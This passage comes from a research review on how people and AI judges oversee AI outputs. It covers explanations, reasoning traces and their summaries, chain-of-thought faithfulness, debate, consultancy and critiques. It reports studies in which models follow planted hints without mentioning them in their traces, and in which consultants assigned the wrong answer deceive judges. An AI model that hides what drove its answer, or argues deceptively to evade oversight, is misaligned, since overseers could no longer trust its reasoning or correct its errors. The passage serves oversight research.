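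| Diagnosing skin diseases | 153 physicians; 320 medical students did the same task | Written explanation | Physicians 8.1 points less accurate, not significant |
| Diagnosing from CT and MRI scans | 101 radiologists, general and subspecialist | Step-by-step reasons, or a list of alternatives | Reasons 7.2 points better than a bare answer; the list no better |
| Diagnosing melanoma | 76 dermatologists | Explanation | 2.8 points more accurate |
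| Reading X-rays | 222 radiologists and other doctors | Marks on the image | Other doctors more accurate; no significant effect on radiologists |
| Judging tutors' praise | 47 tutors, 48 lay people | Written reasons | More overreliance, no significant change in accuracy |
| Building with a robot | 17 experts, 13 novices | Short phrase or diagram of rules | Novices faster with the phrase; experts slower with explanations |

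Only the robot experiment shows a true reversal, and that reversal is in speed. The X-ray experiment shows at most a smaller benefit for experts. The skin disease results could reflect either a reversal or no difference, because the physicians' loss wasn't significant and the lay people did an easier task. The tutoring experiment provides no evidence for or against a reversal, since its experts had no advantage in skill.

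The results for radiologists and dermatologists contradict the simple claim that detail makes experts worse. They don't rule out a reversal in the full sense, which includes detail helping experts less than novices, because novices might have gained even more. Cognitive load theory predicts harm only when an explanation repeats what the reader knows, and explanations of cases from a medical journal's diagnostic challenge may teach even a subspecialist something. A good Minecraft player can already see what the robot is doing, so an explanation is more likely to be redundant.

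Under that defence, no result could count against the theory, because any benefit to an expert would mean that the explanation wasn't redundant. To test the theory, researchers would have to establish beforehand what the reader knows about each case. Spitzer and colleagues came close by dividing their patients into an easier and a harder half, based on how well radiologists without AI had done. If redundancy were the problem, step-by-step reasons should have lost their advantage on the easier half. The trend was similar in both halves, although each had only ten patients.

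The evidence that experts are better at resisting wrong answers is stronger than the evidence that detail harms experts. Expert birdwatchers kept more of their correct answers, and tutors accepted fewer wrong labels than lay people did, though the tutors were no more accurate. But the tutors lost most of that resistance when they saw written reasons, so an overseer's record with predictions alone may not indicate how well they will catch errors when the AI also gives reasons.

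## Reading a model's reasoning step by step

The step-by-step reasons that helped radiologists averaged 189 words. Many current models write far more than that before they answer, in what is called a reasoning trace or chain of thought. Developers have models write these traces mainly because it makes the answers more accurate, not because it helps overseers judge them.

### The trace and the version users see

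Palod and colleagues had participants judge answers to Indian engineering exam problems. In one example, the task is to integrate x² cos x / (1 + eˣ) from −π/2 to π/2. In the raw trace, DeepSeek R1 starts with a known trick for integrals of this form and goes back to prove it. It then integrates by parts twice, arrives at π²/4 − 2, and goes over the conditions for the trick again.

A second model, GPT-4o-mini, condensed the trace to under 250 words. Its summary gives the trick, mentions integration by parts, and then states the result with the words "After performing the necessary calculations, we find". A sign error in those calculations would give π²/4 + 2, which is another of the exam's four options. A reader could find that error in the raw trace but not in the summary, which omits the calculations. Palod and colleagues note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what seem to be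 summaries instead of raw traces.

*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) distinguishes a reasoning trace from its representation, the form in which a user sees it. The same reasoning can appear as a plain list of steps, a plan followed by its execution, or a series of smaller questions.

### Whether the trace shows what decided the answer

A reasoning trace is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes this as a path that runs from the question, through the written reasoning, to the answer. In an unfaithful trace, the path runs straight from the question to the answer. The written steps may still look plausible, so a reader can't detect this from the text.

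Researchers look for shortcuts by altering the model's reasoning or the question it is given. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes several early tests, such as inserting a mistake into the reasoning or replacing all of it with filler. If the answer stays the same, the model probably didn't need the reasoning. Another test adds a hint to the question, such as that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. If the model switches to A and the professor doesn't appear in the trace, researchers count the trace as unfaithful.

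The 2025 dispute over faithfulness was largely about these hints. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites experiments from 2023 and 2025 in which models frequently followed a hint without mentioning it. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) tested three small models and found that when a hint changed the answer, at least 80% of the traces didn't mention it.

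But Zaman and Srivastava argued that many of these traces were incomplete rather than unfaithful. When they replaced such traces with an ellipsis, the answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many of their settings, so some of the text must have affected the answer. They also had the models try each question repeatedly. One model had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning the professor hint at least once in 16 attempts.

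That figure is less reassuring than it sounds, because an overseer normally sees only one attempt. If each attempt had a 13% chance of mentioning the professor, 16 attempts would produce at least one mention about 89% of the time. Extra attempts also made little difference when the hint was in the question's metadata or formatting. If a model chose A because of the professor, the overseer needs to know that, whether a trace that omits it is called unfaithful or incomplete.

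Traces are probably more informative on hard problems. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites findings that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer. It also cites 2026 work on "performative" reasoning, in which a model keeps writing long after its answer is fixed.

People may also misjudge which steps in a trace influence later ones. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, measured this influence, then asked people to identify the influential steps. People were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. On questions where people mostly agreed, the majority answer was still right only 42% of the time.

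As with the maze routes, faithfulness matters less for problems like the integral, where an overseer can check the working directly.

### Six formats for the same problems

Lim and colleagues tested whether the format of the reasoning affects how well people find errors in it. They used school arithmetic, logic puzzles and questions that required combining several facts. OpenAI's GPT-5 answered each problem in six formats, and the researchers kept only the 27 of the 140 problems that it got right in all six. They then put a single error into some of the solutions, either a wrong calculation or a false premise.

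Fifty people completed the experiment. Each worked on three problems of one type and saw each problem in all six formats, in random order. On one problem they looked for errors, on another they picked out the important steps, and on the third they rated how much they would rely on the reasoning. At the end they chose the format they found most helpful, though five saw no difference.

| Format | Votes for most helpful | False alarms on correct reasoning | Errors located |
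|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 3 | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| Plain steps | 11 | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| Several sets of steps with a majority vote | 0 | 12.5% | 73.2% |
| Plan, then its execution | 13 | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| Smaller questions answered in order | 11 | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| Template from similar problems | 7 | 17.4% | 52.2% |

People raised the fewest false alarms and located the most errors when they read plain steps. The plan format got the most votes, but people who used it raised more than twice as many false alarms and located far fewer errors. Lim and colleagues conclude that people's preferences are a poor guide to which format helps them check reasoning.

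These percentages come from small samples. Plain steps led to two false alarms and the plan format to five, each out of 26 correct solutions, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.42 by Fisher's exact test). The difference in locating errors, 21 out of 22 against 12 out of 21, is more convincing (p = 0.004), though comparing the best of six formats with one of the worst exaggerates it somewhat. Both tests treat the judgements as independent.

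The last column also covers only cases in which someone marked a particular step as wrong. People noticed that something was wrong in 92–96% of the flawed solutions across all formats, and they did as well with the direct answer as with any other format. So the format affected whether people could find the error much more than whether they knew there was one. This matters more to an overseer who has to correct the output than to one who only has to reject it.

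People may have noticed so many errors because they saw the same problem six times. A participant who had already read a correct solution could spot an error in a later one by comparing the two, which an overseer with only one trace can't do.

Lim and colleagues don't establish why the plan format made errors harder to locate. One possible reason is that the execution can repeat a fact stated in the plan, so a reader may mark the wrong one of the two places. The plan format didn't make the important steps much clearer either. When asked which step contributed most to the answer, people agreed only modestly in every format. Agreement ranged from 0.11 to 0.37, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, and was lower for the plan format (0.26) than for plain steps (0.30).

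The solutions averaged fewer than four steps, so the experiment can't show what would happen with long traces. The participants came from courses taught by the lead investigator at one university, and the original answers were all correct. Lim and colleagues asked people about their experience with programming and technical reading but didn't compare results by experience, so the findings can't show whether the best format differs between beginners and experts.

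### Preferred formats and effective ones

Preference and performance do conflict, but it is easy to exaggerate how much. The plan format beat plain steps by only 13 votes to 11. Plain steps also got the highest average ratings for reliance (4.04 out of 5) and ease of understanding (4.12), and the most votes for making errors easy to detect. Sixteen people said the format with smaller questions best helped them evaluate a solution critically, more than for any other format. This format had the highest false alarm rate, but people located 90.5% of its errors.

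More worryingly, people were less inclined to check the formats that looked more thorough. On a scale from 1 (would definitely verify the reasoning) to 5 (would not verify it), the direct answer averaged 1.84 and the plan format averaged 2.64, the highest of any format. People located only 57.1% of the errors in the plan format.

Palod and colleagues found a similar problem when they asked people whether the reasoning helped them understand how the model got its answer. People rated the raw trace as helpful 56.5% of the time. Only half of all the answers in the experiment were right, but when people rated the trace as helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly. When they rated it as unhelpful, they accepted 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly. These figures don't show that unhelpful traces make people more careful, because the answers behind those traces may have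 been easier to judge. Still, a designer who kept only the traces people rated as helpful would be keeping the ones whose answers people judged less accurately.

### Missing steps and confident wording

The errors in Lim and colleagues' experiment were all visible in the text. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, also tested missing steps. They showed 800 people an image and a description of a social situation, along with an AI model's verdict and reasoning on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. Each person saw one case, in which the reasoning was sound, left out an important step, contradicted itself, or included an invented detail. People said whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system from 1 to 7.

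| Reasoning | Said there was an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Missing steps were by far the hardest errors to notice, and also the most common when the researchers examined reasoning from six AI models. A reader can find a contradiction by comparing two sentences, but finding a missing step requires knowing what should be there. Some people may have thought the missing step too obvious to state. People who missed an error of any kind trusted the system almost as much (3.12) as people who read sound reasoning (3.23), while those who noticed one trusted it much less (1.99).

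Park and colleagues also varied the tone by adding words such as "definitely" or "perhaps". People reported an error in 50.4% of cases with hedged wording, 47.0% with neutral wording and 40.5% with confident wording. Tone had no significant effect on agreement or trust. These percentages appear to include cases with sound reasoning, since the average for the three flawed kinds alone was about 58%. Confident wording may therefore have made people less willing to report errors in both sound and flawed reasoning, without making them worse at distinguishing the two.

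Moral questions often have no agreed answer, so this experiment doesn't show how tone affects oversight accuracy. *Seeing the Reasoning* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used factual questions instead. Each of 68 people saw six answers from a language model, three with correct reasoning and three with flawed. The reasoning ended with a statement of confidence, a statement of doubt or neither. It appeared immediately, after a delay or when people clicked a button.

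People accepted 94% of answers with correct reasoning and 86% of those with flawed reasoning. They accepted 96% of answers after a statement of confidence, 91% with no such statement and 84% after a statement of doubt. When and how the reasoning appeared made no significant difference, but with 22 or 23 people in each group, the study would have detected only a fairly large effect.

People who reject an answer because its reasoning is flawed may be rejecting a correct answer. In the researchers' example, the model correctly answers that Miami is not on the American West Coast. The flawed reasoning places Miami in California, then says it is on the Atlantic and reaches the same answer. If all the answers were correct, as the design suggests, the drop from 94% to 86% was a rise in underreliance.

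Reading a model's reasoning may also distract people from things they know that the AI doesn't. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), 752 people screened job applicants with help from a language model that showed no reasoning, a little or a lot. Seeing the reasoning increased their trust in the AI but made them use less of their own knowledge. This could be a serious problem for expert overseers, who are useful partly because they know things the model doesn't.

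### AI judges as a comparison

AI models can read many more traces than people can, so researchers have tested models as judges. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) tested ten models as judges of answers, with and without the reasoning behind them. On one set of 500 factual questions, the answers came from Qwen3-8B, a small model that was right 23.2% of the time. The table shows one weak judge and two strong ones. The rates and d′, a measure of how well a judge tells right answers from wrong ones, are calculated from the published figures.

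| Judge | Accepted right answers, without → with reasoning | Rejected wrong answers, without → with reasoning | d′, without → with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 84% → 96% | 50% → 14% | 1.02 → 0.65 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 91% → 75% | 55% → 77% | 1.49 → 1.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91% → 56% | 71% → 92% | 1.88 → 1.59 |

The weak judge accepted nearly every answer once it had the reasoning. The strong judges became more accurate, with DeepSeek-V3.1 going from 63.4% to 76.2% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 75.8% to 84.0%. The strong judges' d′ didn't rise, although Tu and colleagues describe them as more selective. They rejected more right answers as well as more wrong ones, which improved their accuracy because most of the answers were wrong. Even strong judges accepted more answers when the reasoning came from DeepSeek-V3.1, a more capable model than Qwen3-8B.

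To test fluency, the researchers inserted four true but irrelevant sentences, such as one about how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun. Inserting them at the start of the reasoning cut Qwen3-8B's acceptance rate from 91.0% to 61.0% and GPT-4o's from 48.6% to 18.4%. Inserting them at the end cut the rates only to 86.0% and 39.2%. So smooth text made the judges more willing to accept an answer.

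The weak judges resemble the lay people in the mole experiment, who accepted more of the AI's answers, right and wrong, when the answers came with written explanations. The strong judges' resistance to wrong answers looks a little like expertise. Models also share people's difficulty in noticing missing steps. When Park and colleagues gave their moral cases to six AI models, the models found 30–68% of the missing steps and 70–94% of the contradictions.

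But experiments with models as judges can't replace experiments on people. Tu and colleagues classed models as strong or weak by their size and general ability to answer questions, while a radiologist differs from a lay person in knowledge of one subject. A careful expert would also work through the problem before giving a verdict, which the judges weren't allowed to do. And a model has no human working memory to overload and doesn't get bored or skim, so its results can't show whether a long trace hinders an expert as cognitive load theory predicts.

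An AI judge's results can also change with the wording of its instructions. In Park and colleagues' tests, one AI judge found 31% of missing steps with a general instruction and 79% with a list of error types, and its false alarm rate was 20% both times. When told to look for missing steps, it found 90% of them but also reported errors in half of the cases that had none. People's results may also depend on their instructions, but there is no reason to expect the same numbers.

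### Long traces and their summaries

*Shorthand for Thought* (2026) includes one complete reasoning trace of 3,174 tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. At the usual rate of three words to four tokens, that is about 2,400 words, or ten minutes of reading at 240 words a minute. None of the experiments described here on finding errors in reasoning is known to have used traces close to that length.

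The closest evidence comes from interviews and small usability tests. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) reports interviews with people about how they look for errors in long traces. They found the traces repetitive and badly organised, and lost track of which conclusions followed from which premises when the reasoning branched or corrected itself. Some checked the overall plan, some the key assumptions, and some looked for repetition as a sign that the model was having trouble. Several fell back on web searches or their own knowledge.

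Repeated backtracking may be a sign that a model's answer is wrong. *Shorthand for Thought* compares a trace that reached the right answer with one that didn't, and the wrong one had much more backtracking and fewer checks. That is only one pair of traces, but a summary that gives just the final line of argument would leave out the backtracking.

Diagrams can make a long trace easier to understand. In *ReTrace* (2025), people described a model's strategy somewhat better with either of two visual layouts than with the raw text (a median of 1.5 versus 1.0 on a three-point scale). Some were surprised by how much of the trace the model spent re-evaluating its work. But the test measured how well people understood the trace, and someone who understands a trace well could still accept a wrong answer.

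Finding an error in a long trace doesn't show that the answer is wrong, either. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) mapped how the steps in models' reasoning depend on one another and found that most errors played no part in the final answer, often because the model had abandoned that line of reasoning. An overseer who rejected every answer with an error in its trace would reject many correct ones. To avoid that, the overseer has to work out which steps the answer depends on, and people in Levy and colleagues' experiment were barely better than chance at a similar task.

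A good summary could help by leaving out the abandoned attempts. Palod and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison between summaries and raw traces.

| | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Raw trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, people accepted wrong answers about equally often with the raw trace and with the answer alone. This doesn't support their conclusion that traces make people accept wrong answers as well as right ones. d′, which measures how well people told right answers from wrong ones, was highest with the raw trace (0.57), lower with the summary (0.39) and lowest with the answer alone (0.16). With about 25 people in each group and four wrong answers per person, the study is too small to establish that order.

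The summaries may not have shown some of the errors, but the experiment didn't test for this. A test would require planting an error in a long trace, having a model summarise the trace, and checking whether the error appears in the summary and, if so, whether readers find it. Park and colleagues' results give some reason to expect problems, because a summary leaves out steps by design and people are bad at noticing what is missing.

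Several people in Sun and colleagues' experiment asked for a summary first, with the full reasoning available on request. That would save time, but it would help them catch an error only if something in the summary prompted them to open the right part. In the summary of the integral, the phrase "necessary calculations" gives a reader no reason to suspect a sign error.

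## Judging from debates and critiques

A summary rarely shows an overseer which step to check, but a second AI system could point it out if its job were to argue against the answer. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a judge picks one. A debate usually gives the judge more to read than a single explanation, so it is worth the extra reading only if the second side makes the first easier to judge.

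### From question to verdict

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, used a science fiction story about an alien ship that has trapped some humans. The question is what the ship is mainly concerned with. The two answers are delivering the passengers unharmed to its masters and delivering them unharmed to bounty hunters.

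Under the rules that Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) used in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, a debate on such a question goes like this:

1. The judge, who hasn't read the story, sees the question and both answers and says how likely each seems.
2. Two debaters who have read the story write opening statements at the same time, in up to 750 characters each. Up to 250 of those can be quotations, which the software highlights so that the judge knows they are genuine.
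3. The judge comments or asks questions, and updates the probabilities.
4. The debaters reply in turn.
5. The judge either ends the debate, making the current probabilities the verdict, or pays a small penalty for another round.

The judge's score is the base-2 logarithm of the probability they assigned to the right answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. Before that deduction, a judge who assigns the right answer 80% scores −0.32, and one who assigns it 90% scores −0.15, so moving from 80% to 90% raises the score if it takes no more than three extra rounds.

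In the alien ship example, the writer defending the bounty hunters answer quoted the ship's worry that damaged passengers would displease its masters, and argued that bounty hunters also want their captives unharmed. The opposing writer replied that the story never mentions bounty hunters, and quoted the ship: "My masters merely wish to question and examine you." A judge without the story can't confirm that it never mentions them. But the first writer has the whole text and a strong reason to quote any mention of bounty hunters, so the absence of such a quote is evidence that there isn't one.

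### What an opponent adds

Suppose a wrong answer rests on ten claims, nine of them true. A judge working alone may have to check all ten. An opponent who knows the subject can point to the false one, so the judge only has to check that claim. This saves more checking when the argument is longer.

Debate saves the judge effort only if, as Irving and colleagues assumed, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. A judge who can't check the disputed claim can't tell whether an objection to it is valid, and now has two persuasive texts to keep in mind instead of one. In the original proposal, a judge could settle a whole debate by assessing one small disputed part, but in most experiments judges have read the full transcript, so they have saved less effort than they would in theory.

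Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI system argues for one answer and the judge can question it. They assign it the wrong answer in half of the sessions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept a single model's answer is in much the same position as this judge, although a model in ordinary use should be wrong less than half the time. A critique is simpler than either debate or consultancy. One AI system gives an answer, another comments on the answer's faults, and the exchange may end there.

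### Short debates with the text at hand

The first tests on people were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave 194 people 90 seconds to answer a question about a roughly 5,000-word story. Everyone could search the story. Some also saw short extracts that professional writers had picked to support each of two answers, and some saw the extracts and a written argument for each answer.

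Extracts helped people answer correctly, but adding arguments didn't. On the roughly half of questions with the most tempting wrong answers, people were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with extracts and 71.7% with extracts and arguments. The experiment may not have tested the arguments fairly. Each could be up to 500 characters long, so reading both could take about 40 seconds, yet the median time rose only from 54 to 57 seconds. People must have skimmed the arguments or spent less time on the story. Of 91 people who answered a survey, 21 said they had ignored the arguments from the start or given up on them.

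In the two-turn experiment, Parrish and colleagues added a counter-argument to each side, chose the 16 most accurate of 32 judges and allowed them five minutes per judgement. The judges were right 74.8% of the time without arguments, 72.8% with opening arguments and 72.2% with counter-arguments as well. None of these differences was significant. When the researchers changed the scoring so that judges scored best by answering only if they were at least 75% sure, they gave wrong answers about equally often with arguments (13.3%) and without (13.7%). Sixteen judges are too few to rule out a small effect in either direction.

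### Debates about a text the judge can't read

Michael and colleagues kept the story from the judges and gave the debaters more room to argue. Human debaters, mostly from a university debating team, stood in for future AI systems. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies (p = 0.04). The comparison wasn't perfectly controlled, because the consultancies started months later and the group of debaters had changed somewhat.

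Consultants who argued for the wrong answer deceived judges 40% of the time. In 52% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get a key piece of evidence from a dishonest consultant. In a debate, the opponent has a reason to quote that evidence. Michael and colleagues also suggest that judges give more weight to a claim the opponent hasn't refuted, which would explain why debaters persuaded judges with fewer quotations than consultants did.

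Debate helps judges only if the opponent is good at finding evidence. When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, judges were right 78% of the time after debates and 80% after consultancies. GPT-4 was poor at both lying and debating. In its debates, 35% of the quoted text repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% in debates between people.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) improved GPT-4 Turbo's debates by generating 16 versions of each argument and keeping the one that another model rated most persuasive. Human judges were right 88% of the time after debates, 78% after consultancies and 60% with no help. In an earlier study, people who could read the stories had scored 89% on a similar set of questions, so debate nearly made up for not having the text. Of the judges' verdicts on fixed debate transcripts, 65% were given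 with at least 75% confidence, and 94% of those were right.

AI judges reached more accurate verdicts when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate ones when consultants were more persuasive. Persuasion seems to do less harm when someone equally persuasive is arguing the other side. But the AI judges did best when they saw only the quotations, with no arguments, like the people who did best with extracts alone.

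All of these judges lacked the text, which makes it hard to tell whether debate improved their reasoning or just gave them evidence. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tried to separate these effects, using AI models as stand-ins for human judges. Debate beat consultancy on every task. It also beat the judge answering alone when only the debaters could see the text, but results were mixed when judge and debaters had the same information. A radiologist who can see the whole scan is closer to the second case, so Khan and colleagues' 28-point gain over unaided judges is probably a poor guide to how much debate would help the radiologist.

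### Rounds, words and questions

Longer debates haven't clearly produced better verdicts. Khan and colleagues limited each session to three rounds and 900 words. Human judges who could ask questions between rounds were as accurate as those who read a fixed transcript. This surprised the researchers, because judges can use questions to steer a debate towards whatever they are unsure about.

Judges in Michael and colleagues' experiment chose when to stop, and on average they did so after 2.7 rounds in debates and 4.0 in consultancies. The researchers describe debates as 68% of the length of consultancies, which matches the ratio of rounds. But debaters wrote more per round (1,319 characters, compared with 1,004 in consultancies), so multiplying the averages suggests that judges had only about 11% less expert text to read in debates.

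Ending a debate too soon may cause errors. Of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict, 25% ended after a single round and 8% ended as soon as the judge changed sides, before anyone could answer the judge's new reasoning. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring another round in both cases. They don't say how many correct verdicts came just as early, so an extra round might prevent fewer errors than these figures imply.

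Experiments with AI judges suggest that most of the benefit comes from the first exchange. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found that judges were as accurate after one turn as after two. It also tested "double consultancy", in which the judge reads separate arguments for both answers but neither side responds to the other.

| | Easier questions | Harder questions |
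|---|---|---|
| Debate | 82.5% | 65.7% |
| Double consultancy | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Single consultancy | 73.5% | 56.7% |

On the easier questions, hearing both sides accounts for almost all of debate's advantage over a single consultant. On the harder ones, there is a further gap of 3.7 points, which might come from the debaters answering each other.

Length can also mislead people. In Parrish and colleagues' one-turn experiment, every ten extra words in an argument made people 1.2 percentage points more likely to choose its answer, even though arguments for right and wrong answers were about equally long. Khan and colleagues' AI judges had a similar bias, which is one reason for the strict word limits.

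### What judges believed beforehand

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used claims about COVID-19, which people are more likely to have opinions about than a story they haven't read. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. The judges were 34 people who accepted the mainstream scientific view of the disease and 34 sceptics. They completed 448 debates and 448 consultancies with GPT-4o, each with three rounds and a chance to ask questions. The table shows how often they judged the claim correctly before and after each format.

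| | Debate, before → after | Consultancy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream judges | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical judges | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All judges | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Debate improved accuracy by almost the same amount for mainstream and sceptical judges (6.9 and 7.0 points). The abstract reports that it helped mainstream judges more (+15.2%, compared with +4.7% for sceptics), but those figures are the gaps between debate and consultancy at the end. The gap was larger for mainstream judges because consultancy made them less accurate. The gap for sceptics wasn't significant (p = 0.2).

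Holding the mainstream view did little to protect judges from a consultant who argued for the wrong answer. When judges started out right and faced such a consultant, only 39.5% of mainstream judges' final verdicts were right, compared with 60.9% of sceptics'. Judges were much less likely to switch from a right answer to a wrong one after debate, especially if they were unsure. Among right first answers held with less than 40% confidence, 40.7% became wrong after consultancy and 11.8% after debate.

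In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used less familiar subjects, such as 3D-printed organs and supersonic aircraft. Someone who thinks supersonic aircraft never existed will probably also doubt that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. Each person chose between two statements on a subject, read one debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words.

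Accuracy among the 92 people who read debates rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). About 21% switched from wrong to right and 4% from right to wrong. Among the 80 people who had a consultancy instead, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, while average confidence rose from 57% to 73%. These results are good evidence that people corrected themselves after debates, but weaker evidence that debate works better than consultancy, because the debate group happened to start much lower and the difference in final accuracy could easily be due to chance (p is roughly 0.3 by Fisher's exact test).

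Accuracy rose from 20.0% to 44.4% among people who began with a false general belief about the subject, and from 61.7% to 70.2% among those who began with a true one. Neither change was statistically significant on its own. The first group still did worse than chance, so the debates may have made some of them doubt their view without convincing them of the right one.

Another 89 people read a debate and then answered a different question on the same subject. They were right 58.4% of the time, which wasn't significantly better than chance. Carro and colleagues conclude that the benefit carried over, but the experiment doesn't show this.

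In another condition, people discussed the question in small groups for three to ten minutes after the debate. Their accuracy barely changed (63.0% to 62.2%), but their confidence rose from 66% to 71%.

Results for AI judges were more mixed than the title suggests. When the judges' instructions planted no belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9% (not a significant change), and the small model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The larger models already knew most of the answers, so a debate could add little.

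### Advisers that are usually right

Making consultants argue for the wrong answer half the time gives a clean comparison, but it favours debate. If *p* is 50%, accuracy is the average of *f*, the share of correct outputs that people accept, and *c*, the catch rate. Most AI systems that people oversee are right far more than half the time, so accuracy depends more on *f* than on *c*.

Rahman and colleagues' published counts make it possible to work out both rates. After consultancy, people accepted the consultant's answer 84% of the time when it was right and rejected it 37% of the time when it was wrong. After debate, they were right 70% of the time overall. Suppose that people would behave the same way with an AI system that was right 90% of the time, and that in debates they would be equally good at accepting its right answers and rejecting its wrong ones. Over 1,000 cases, the results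 would be:

| | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs accepted | 755 | 631 |
| False alarms | 145 | 269 |
| Errors caught | 37 | 70 |
| Errors accepted | 63 | 30 |
| Final judgements right | 792 | 701 |

Debate catches nearly twice as many errors as consultancy but adds 124 false alarms. It is the better choice only if accepting an error is at least 3.8 times as harmful as a false alarm. On these figures, consultancy is more accurate overall when the AI is right more than about 70% of the time.

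The number of false alarms is probably overstated, because a judge who knew that the AI was usually right, and which side it had originally chosen, would be more inclined to believe that side. Kenton and colleagues came closer to these conditions by letting the AI choose which answer to defend, and their AI judges still accepted wrong answers less often in debates than in consultancies. So in a more realistic set-up, debate still seems better than consultancy for catching errors, but it may not be better for overall accuracy.

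### Written critiques

A critique points out possible faults without requiring the overseer to read a full case for another answer. The two best-known experiments on people are by William Saunders and colleagues (2022) and Nat McAleese and colleagues (2024). According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), these experiments showed that AI-written critiques help people find flaws in summaries and in computer code written by AI. But the critiques sometimes included invented faults.

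A critique that invents a fault can lead an overseer to reject a correct output. For example, suppose critiques raise an overseer's catch rate by 40 percentage points but also make the overseer reject an extra 5% of correct outputs. If the AI is right 90% of the time, accuracy changes by 0.1 × 40 − 0.9 × 5 = −0.5 percentage points. If we counted only the flaws that overseers find, the critiques would seem purely beneficial.

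Saunders and colleagues also found that larger models write better critiques but produce outputs that are harder to criticise. As models grow, the improvement in their critiques may therefore only offset the added difficulty of finding flaws in their outputs.

Elasky and colleagues tested whether critiques help AI judges assess answers to code and logic problems that the judges could see in full. The critic could agree with the answer, unlike a debater, who has to oppose it. Critiques improved the verdicts in three of five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge. In those three, a single critique produced almost all of the improvement, and further rounds of rebuttal added nothing measurable.

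In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judges checked less themselves. When one of these judges, gpt-oss-20B, heard only a defence of the answer, it had worked through the problem itself in 82% of its correct verdicts. When a critic took part, that fell to 31%. Elasky and colleagues describe such judges as treating the critic's view as testimony to summarise instead of a claim to verify. People may also check less when given an explanation. In Warren and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, participants who got one were much less likely to open all the evidence.

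### Transcript length and the judge's expertise

None of these experiments on people varied both transcript length and the judge's expertise. The closest result comes from Khan and colleagues' tests with AI judges, where weaker models became less accurate when debates had more rounds, while strong ones such as GPT-4 Turbo stayed about as accurate.

That is nearly the opposite of the expertise reversal effect. But half the text in a debate's extra rounds argues for the wrong answer, so those rounds aren't guidance in the usual sense. They may give a beginner who can't tell good arguments from bad more chances to be misled. The comparison is also loose because AI judges differ from people in how they handle long texts.

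We can learn little about experts from the human results, because the judges mostly lacked information rather than skill. A professor of literature who hasn't read the story can hardly answer questions about it better than anyone else. Prior belief isn't a good stand-in for expertise either, since Rahman and colleagues' mainstream judges began only about two to four points more accurate than the sceptics.

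An opponent who points out the weakest claim should be less help to experts who can find it themselves, and little help to novices who can't follow the objection. Carro and colleagues see signs of this in Kenton and colleagues' results, where debate could reduce accuracy if the judge was either much weaker than the debaters or the same model as them. If the pattern holds for people, debates would most help overseers who know enough to check a disputed point but not enough to find it themselves.

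## Training models to write explanations people can check

Debates and critiques rely on a second AI system to expose the first one's mistakes. Developers can also train the first system to write answers whose mistakes are easier to see. But the most common method of training language models on human feedback rewards answers that people like, whether or not people can check those answers.

### How raters' tastes become training

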